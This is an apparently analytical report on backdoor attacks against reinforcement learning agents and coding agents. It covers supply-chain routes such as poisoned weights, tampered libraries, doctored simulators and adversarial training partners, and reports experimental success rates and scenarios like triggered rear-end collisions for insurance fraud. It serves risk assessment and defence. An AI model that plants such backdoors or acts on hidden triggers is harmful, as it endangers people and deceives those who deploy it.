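An attacker needs access during training and a way to present the trigger later. If either is clearly missing, an attack is much harder but still possible. An insider could plant a backdoor in a system that a company built entirely by itself, and an ordinary trigger can appear without anyone placing it, as in the experiments on poisoned pretraining text.

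Some invented numbers show how the answers combine. Suppose the delivery robot has a backdoor and meets the sticker at road crossings 100 times. It drives forward 90% of the time, a car is dangerously close on 5% of those occasions, and a separate brake prevents four collisions in five. The expected number of collisions is

100 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.9.

The figure is 4.5 without the brake. It is 18 even with the brake if the attacker watches the road and shows the sticker only when a car is close. Halving the attack success rate would only halve each figure, so in this example the brake and the attacker's timing matter more than the success rate, which is the number most papers report.

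### How outsiders get into the training process

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who take code or trained policies from public repositories, add standard software libraries, and change as little as possible because small changes can badly hurt performance. Each borrowed part gives its supplier some influence over the finished agent.

Outsourced training gives an outsider the most opportunity to plant a backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that whoever controls the training code can plant one, particularly when a customer hands the training to a more powerful organisation. The customer then has only a finished network to test, like the customer in the road-sign experiment.

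People can download a model or dataset without having a contract with its publisher. MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, has an entry called *Publish Poisoned Models*, which describes an attacker uploading a new model, or an altered copy of an existing open one, to a public registry. Its entry *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes the same approach with training data. Shared datasets mainly threaten offline agents and language models.

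Other reinforcement learning agents usually get their data from a simulator, which someone else may have written. Rathbun and colleagues contrast attacks through the simulator with attacks that edit an agent's stored experience, which often require malware with direct access to the victim's computer memory. The developer of a doctored simulator only has to make it useful, release it, and wait for people to install it.

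| Route | What the outsider controls | What the user can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced training | Everything up to the finished policy | The policy's behaviour in tests |
| Downloaded policy | The weights | Behaviour in tests, and whether the file matches the original publisher's copy |
| Third-party simulator | Observations and the effects of actions | The rewards, and the simulator's code if it is open |
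| Shared dataset | Recorded observations, actions and rewards | The records |
| Training library | How the software handles the agent's experience | The library's code |
| Outside training partner | Its own moves | Those moves, and any code that comes with it |

The last two rows come from papers published in 2025, which tried to answer a complaint about the earlier research.

### Would an attacker with this much access need a backdoor?

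*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) objects that most published attacks assume the attacker has a degree of control that "would obviate the need to attack". Someone who can rewrite an agent's rewards during training can probably also steal the company's files or replace the policy.

The objection is strongest when one computer both trains and runs the agent. An intruder on a trading firm's server, for example, could send bad orders without a backdoor. The objection is much weaker when training and operation are separate. A cloud company that trains a delivery robot's policy may have no connection to the robot once the customer installs the policy, but a backdoor would let the company still influence what the robot does. A backdoor would also let an attacker delay the harm and pass it off as a malfunction. An attacker who only wants the files on the training computer would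 have no reason to build one.

Liu and colleagues answer their own objection by describing an attacker who has no special access. Many agents learn by playing or working alongside other agents, and a developer may get those partners from outside. A driving policy, for example, might practise among simulated drivers that another company supplied. The attacker supplies one such partner, which sees only what any partner would see and makes only legal moves. It plays normally most of the time but occasionally makes the trigger moves. If the victim responds with the attacker's chosen actions, the partner lets it do well for a while, so the victim's own reward function reinforces that response. The chosen response was a fixed sequence of several actions, so the backdoor is close to the action-level kind but not strictly an example of it.

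The paper's summary gives a success rate above 90%, but the full results are more mixed. They cover three two-player Atari games, two learning algorithms (PPO and DQN) and two kinds of network, one that sees only the last ten frames and one with a longer memory. Each cell gives the trigger's success rate with PPO, then with DQN.

| Game | Last ten frames only | Longer memory |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% / 31.4% | 48.0% / 39.0% |
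| Boxing | 35.0% / 33.8% | 91.3% / 86.5% |
| Surround | 67.3% / 53.4% | 83.2% / 84.4% |

Only one of the 12 combinations passed 90%, and the average was 57%. Memory helped because the victim's reward came some time after the actions that earned it. The comparison with older attacks used the most favourable combination, Boxing with memory and PPO, where TrojDRL reached 99.1% and *BACKDOORL* 93.6%.

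The harm also depended on heavy use of the trigger. In the same Boxing test, the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 75.1 when the opponent spent 5% of its steps on trigger moves, and to 13.1 when it spent 30%. An opponent that makes trigger moves that often is not hard to notice. The backdoor was not always well hidden either. In one version of Pong, the victim scored 15.3 without the trigger, compared with 18.9 for a clean agent.

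The partner needs extra code to count its rewards and switch between ways of playing, and a careful user could find that code. Further ordinary training against honest opponents did little to remove the backdoor. In Surround, the trigger's success rate fell from 83.2% to 69.5% after 128,000 more steps.

So the reply partly works, because an attacker can plant a backdoor with far less access than earlier papers assumed. But the attack is then considerably less reliable, and its possible victims are limited to agents that train with an outside partner and later meet an opponent who knows the trigger.

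*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* instead describes outside attackers who act before or after training. In one attack, the outsider tampers with a component of the training software, so every policy trained with it acquires the backdoor. Retraining from scratch usually removes a backdoor, but here it would reintroduce it unless the developer also replaced the component. In the other attack, the outsider alters the weights of a finished policy and uploads the result under a similar name. This requires no access to the training process or its data.

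Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks, altered weights and a tampered component, on six Atari games. The altered weights produced the target action on at least 99% of triggered steps in every game, though normal performance fell to 85% of a clean agent's in Qbert and 87% in Seaquest. The tampered component had success rates of 97% to 100% in three games but only 23% to 31% in the other three. Two defences that restored agents attacked with TrojDRL did not work against the altered weights. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SHINE restored an agent attacked with TrojDRL to a score of 20.9 but left the agent with altered weights at −20.4.

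A user can still catch the altered file by comparing it with the original publisher's copy, since any change to the weights changes the file. The tampered component is harder to catch because few people read a standard library's code. Vyas and colleagues point to real cases of tampered software, including a malicious package that took the place of one used by PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. These cases show that attackers use this route, but they don't show that anyone has used it to plant a backdoor in an agent.

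### Where reinforcement learning is really in use

Attack papers tend to name a sector without establishing that reinforcement learning is in use there. Liu and colleagues mention autonomous driving and automated trading, citing sources that include a 2017 paper that introduced a driving simulator and a 2006 paper on currency trading. Vyas and colleagues cite a 2018 conference paper for autonomous vehicles and, for nuclear fusion, a 2022 study of controlling plasma with magnets. These references show that researchers have applied reinforcement learning to the tasks, but they are poor evidence that learned policies now make decisions in commercial vehicles, trading firms or power stations.

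NIST's taxonomy reports that predictive systems still account for most industrial uses of AI, but it groups reinforcement learning with ordinary classifiers and gives no separate count for it.

Coding agents are the most clearly exposed, and developers increasingly train them with reinforcement learning. NIST describes language models that already browse the web and run commands on a computer. Robots are the next clearest case. Learned policies have flown racing drones and steered a boat on open water, but those were research projects, and a delivery robot on a pavement may well run entirely on conventional software.

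For most sectors, the table below rates how exposed an organisation would be if it put a reinforcement learning agent in charge. The entries are judgements about typical systems, and a particular system could differ a good deal.

| Sector | What outsiders may supply | Can outsiders present a trigger? | Harm from one wrong action | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Simulators, simulated drivers | Yes, from the road | Serious within a second | Common, but limited at speed |
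| Traffic signals | Traffic simulators | Yes, through the traffic itself | Mostly delay | Strong against conflicting green lights |
| Pavement robots | Simulators | Yes | Usually small, except near traffic | Braking software |
| Warehouse robots | Simulators | Rarely, on a closed site | Moderate | Usually strong |
| Drones | Simulators | Yes, outdoors | Serious within seconds | Weaker, because stopping is unsafe |
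| Energy and industry | Models of the plant | Rarely | From negligible to very serious | Usually strong |
| Network defence | Simulated networks | Yes, through network traffic | Serious if nobody notices | Varies |
| Trading | Market simulators with built-in traders | Yes, by placing orders | Limited by order size | Usually strong |
| Coding agents | Web text, datasets, checkpoints | Yes, through text the agent reads | Serious at once | Depends on permissions |

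### Road vehicles and traffic control

Anyone can use a public road, so a car's sensors are about as easy to reach as any agent's. *Stop-and-Go* used ordinary traffic as its trigger, specifically a combination of two cars' speeds and the gap between them. Besides the congestion attack, it simulated a form of insurance fraud. Many countries hold the driver behind responsible for a rear-end collision, so a fraudster could profit by getting an automated car to hit their car from behind.

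The researchers simulated a circular road 230 metres long with 21 vehicles, one of which used a learned controller to smooth the traffic. When the fraudster's car slowed down ahead, the backdoored car accelerated and hit it about a second later. A clean controller in the same situation braked at 2.98 m/s² and avoided the collision.

The crash happened in all 20 simulations, which began from different starting conditions. That result is still consistent with the attack failing up to about 14% of the time. The simulations varied the traffic rather than the training, so they provide little evidence of how often a second attempt to plant the backdoor would work. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for a clean one. The attack also worked on a two-lane version of the road, where the crash blocked one lane and set off stop-and-go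 waves in the other.

The reported speeds and acceleration imply a collision at roughly 9 km/h, which is enough for an insurance claim but unlikely to injure anyone badly. The same backdoor could do far more damage on a fast road, though the experiment doesn't show that the trigger would work there. A separate emergency braking system might have prevented the crash.

The evidence for real-world use is indirect. *Stop-and-Go* builds on a physical experiment in which one automated car on a circular track removed traffic waves, but that car followed a simple hand-written rule. The learned controller in *Stop-and-Go* ran only in simulation.

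Traffic signals are also exposed to outsiders, because every driver who approaches a junction changes what its sensors record. The harm is much smaller, because signal cabinets commonly contain a separate device that switches the lights to a flashing warning if two crossing roads get a green light at once. A policy that chooses only how long each green lasts could cause long queues but would be unlikely to cause a crash.

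### Robots and drones

Researchers have shown backdoored robots colliding with objects in the laboratory, which makes mobile robots one of the better-tested cases. Their exposure depends heavily on where they operate. A robot on a pavement passes hundreds of strangers a day, any of whom could try to trigger the backdoor by holding up an object or sticking something to a wall. In a warehouse, an attacker would first have to get inside or persuade an employee to help.

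The warehouse robot may do more damage when it goes wrong. A loaded machine weighing 500 kg and moving at 2 metres per second has 1,000 joules of kinetic energy, about 2,000 times as much as a small laboratory robot. If it can brake at 2 m/s², it needs one metre to stop, so even a short-range safety sensor can prevent most collisions, provided the policy can't switch it off. Warehouse operators can also keep people and robots apart, which isn't possible on a pavement.

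Drones are more exposed than ground robots because their cameras see a large area, much of it open to the public, where an attacker could place a trigger, and because they cannot pull over. A drone that cuts its motors at 30 metres hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at nearly 90 km/h, if air resistance is ignored. The risk depends heavily on which decisions the learned policy makes. If it only picks the route and conventional software keeps the drone level, the worst target action might be a wrong turn, which a fixed boundary on the map could contain. If the policy drives the motors directly, it is much harder for a second system to correct a bad action.

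### Industrial control, network defence and trading

Vyas and colleagues include nuclear fusion among the sensitive uses of reinforcement learning, but they tested their attacks only on games. Outsiders usually can't physically reach a plant's sensors, and one who had broken into the control network could send false readings to a controller that has no backdoor. It is therefore hard to explain why such an attacker would need a backdoor. A backdoor makes the most sense for a supplier who built the controller, has no access to the plant afterwards, and chose a trigger that the plant will produce by itself.

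The time available to correct a harmful action varies widely between deployments. The temperature of a large building takes many minutes to respond to a bad setting, so an operator can notice and override it. Plasma in a fusion device can become unstable in milliseconds, so only an automatic system could react in time. Many plants have protective equipment that shuts down a process when pressure or temperature leaves a safe range, regardless of the controller's commands. This equipment helps protect the plant, but a backdoor that forces repeated shutdowns could still be very expensive in lost production.

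Network defence agents have an unusual weakness because their job is to observe intruders, the people with the most reason to activate a backdoor. Researchers have used a simulated network to test a backdoor that keeps the agent idle. A second, independent detector would help against this kind of backdoor.

Anyone who places an order in a market changes the data that other traders see. Some market simulators also include artificial traders, the kind of outside training partner that concerned Liu and colleagues. The harm is easier to limit than in most sectors because financial losses are easy to measure. Suppose a firm never lets its agent put more than 1% of its capital into one order, and a bad order loses 2% of its value. A single wrong action then costs 0.02% of the firm's capital, and 50 of them cost about 1%. A rule that stops trading after a 0.5% loss would stop the agent after 25.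 Without those rules, an attacker who knows what the agent will buy next could take the other side of the trade and collect the loss as profit.

### Coding agents

Coding agents do poorly on the first three questions, and the answer to the fourth is uncertain. Their developers build them from web text, datasets and checkpoints that other people produced. The agents read files, web pages and error messages that almost anyone could have written, and a single command can do lasting damage before a person has looked at it. An attacker also doesn't have to be nearby. Unlike a sticker, which can mislead only the robots that pass it, a line of text in a popular software package could reach thousands of agents on the same day.

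An agent's protection depends on the permissions and isolation its owner has set up, so two copies of the same agent can differ more in exposure than a drone and a warehouse robot do.

That makes coding agents the most exposed of the nine groups, and they are also where reinforcement learning is most clearly in use. But the strongest experiments on them did not use reinforcement learning to plant the backdoor. Road vehicles would come second, mainly because one wrong action can kill someone, and drones third. Both rankings depend on the assumption that a learned policy controls the vehicle directly, which the attack papers don't establish.

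### What official guidance covers

NIST states that its taxonomy covers attacks on all viable learning methods, including reinforcement learning, but it defines a backdoor more narrowly, in terms of a model that misclassifies inputs containing the trigger. MITRE D3FEND likewise describes *Poison AI Model* in terms of changes limited to certain categories in predictive models, or to certain topics, concepts or facts in generative ones. Neither definition refers to an agent that takes a particular action. Someone who discovered such an agent could still file it under these headings, but a search of the records for "reinforcement learning" might then miss it.

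NIST's advice is sensible but incomplete. For poisoned data, it suggests access controls, checks on the data, and records of where the data came from. It calls the design of models that can withstand poisoning through the supply chain "a critical open problem". Formally verifying the training program, as engineers do for some cryptographic software, is difficult because training involves so much randomness. NIST also notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers.

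PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes MITRE data, lists code signing among the protections against poisoned models. A digital signature proves that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it. Checking it would expose an altered copy of someone else's policy but not a doctored simulator signed by its own developer, so the user would still have to decide whether to trust the developer.

### The incident record

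NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists three documented cases. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter within a day of its release, after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. In the third case, someone submitted many variants of a piece of ransomware to a virus-sharing platform, which led VirusTotal to misclassify that ransomware family.

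NIST presents none of these as a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them, and the attackers needed no other access. A policy that stops learning before release can't be attacked this way, but a fleet of robots that keeps updating its policy from what it encounters on the street might be. The question about outside data therefore applies after release as well as before.

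MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It had 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). A project that ended with the April 2026 update added more than 20 others and expanded coverage of language models and agents, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). Their account doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

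Some of the case studies describe demonstrations by researchers rather than crimes or accidents, and ATLAS now rates each technique by the strength of the evidence that it works. The lowest rating, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and backdoors in reinforcement learning agents clearly meet that standard. PromptRiskDB lists the rating "demonstrated" for poisoning a model and the higher rating "realized" for poisoning training data. Both ratings cover every type of machine learning, so the "realized" rating doesn't show that anyone has attacked a reinforcement learning agent.

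Neither NIST's list nor these accounts of ATLAS contain a confirmed backdoor in a deployed reinforcement learning system. The accounts are summaries, so the full case files could still contain one, as could other incident databases.

Even if a complete search found nothing, that would be weak evidence of safety, partly because the record is so small. NIST counted more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, or about 340 for every case study in ATLAS in 2025. Entries also depend on someone reporting an incident or submitting research. Trend Micro, a security company, submitted its own research on an attack through cloud infrastructure, but a company whose robot has injured someone has less reason to publish the details.

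A successful backdoor attack may never be recognized as an attack. The insurance fraud in *Stop-and-Go*, for example, would leave a dented bumper and a driver with an apparently valid claim. To find the cause, an investigator would have to suspect the policy, recreate the traffic conditions closely enough to trigger the backdoor, and show that a clean policy behaves differently.

How much we can infer from the lack of public reports depends on how likely people are to recognise and publish an incident. If they recognised and published one in 20, there would be a 36% chance that 20 incidents produced no reports (0.95²⁰), and it would take 59 incidents to bring that chance below 5%. If they published half, five incidents would bring it below 5%. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious attacks, such as a trigger that makes one model of robot crash repeatedly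 in public, but almost none against a few careful ones.

The public record is poor evidence of how well deployed agents would withstand an attack, because a clean record may only mean that few people have tried. Outside language models, there may be few reinforcement learning agents that an attacker would gain much from controlling, and criminals have had easier targets in spam filters and ordinary software.
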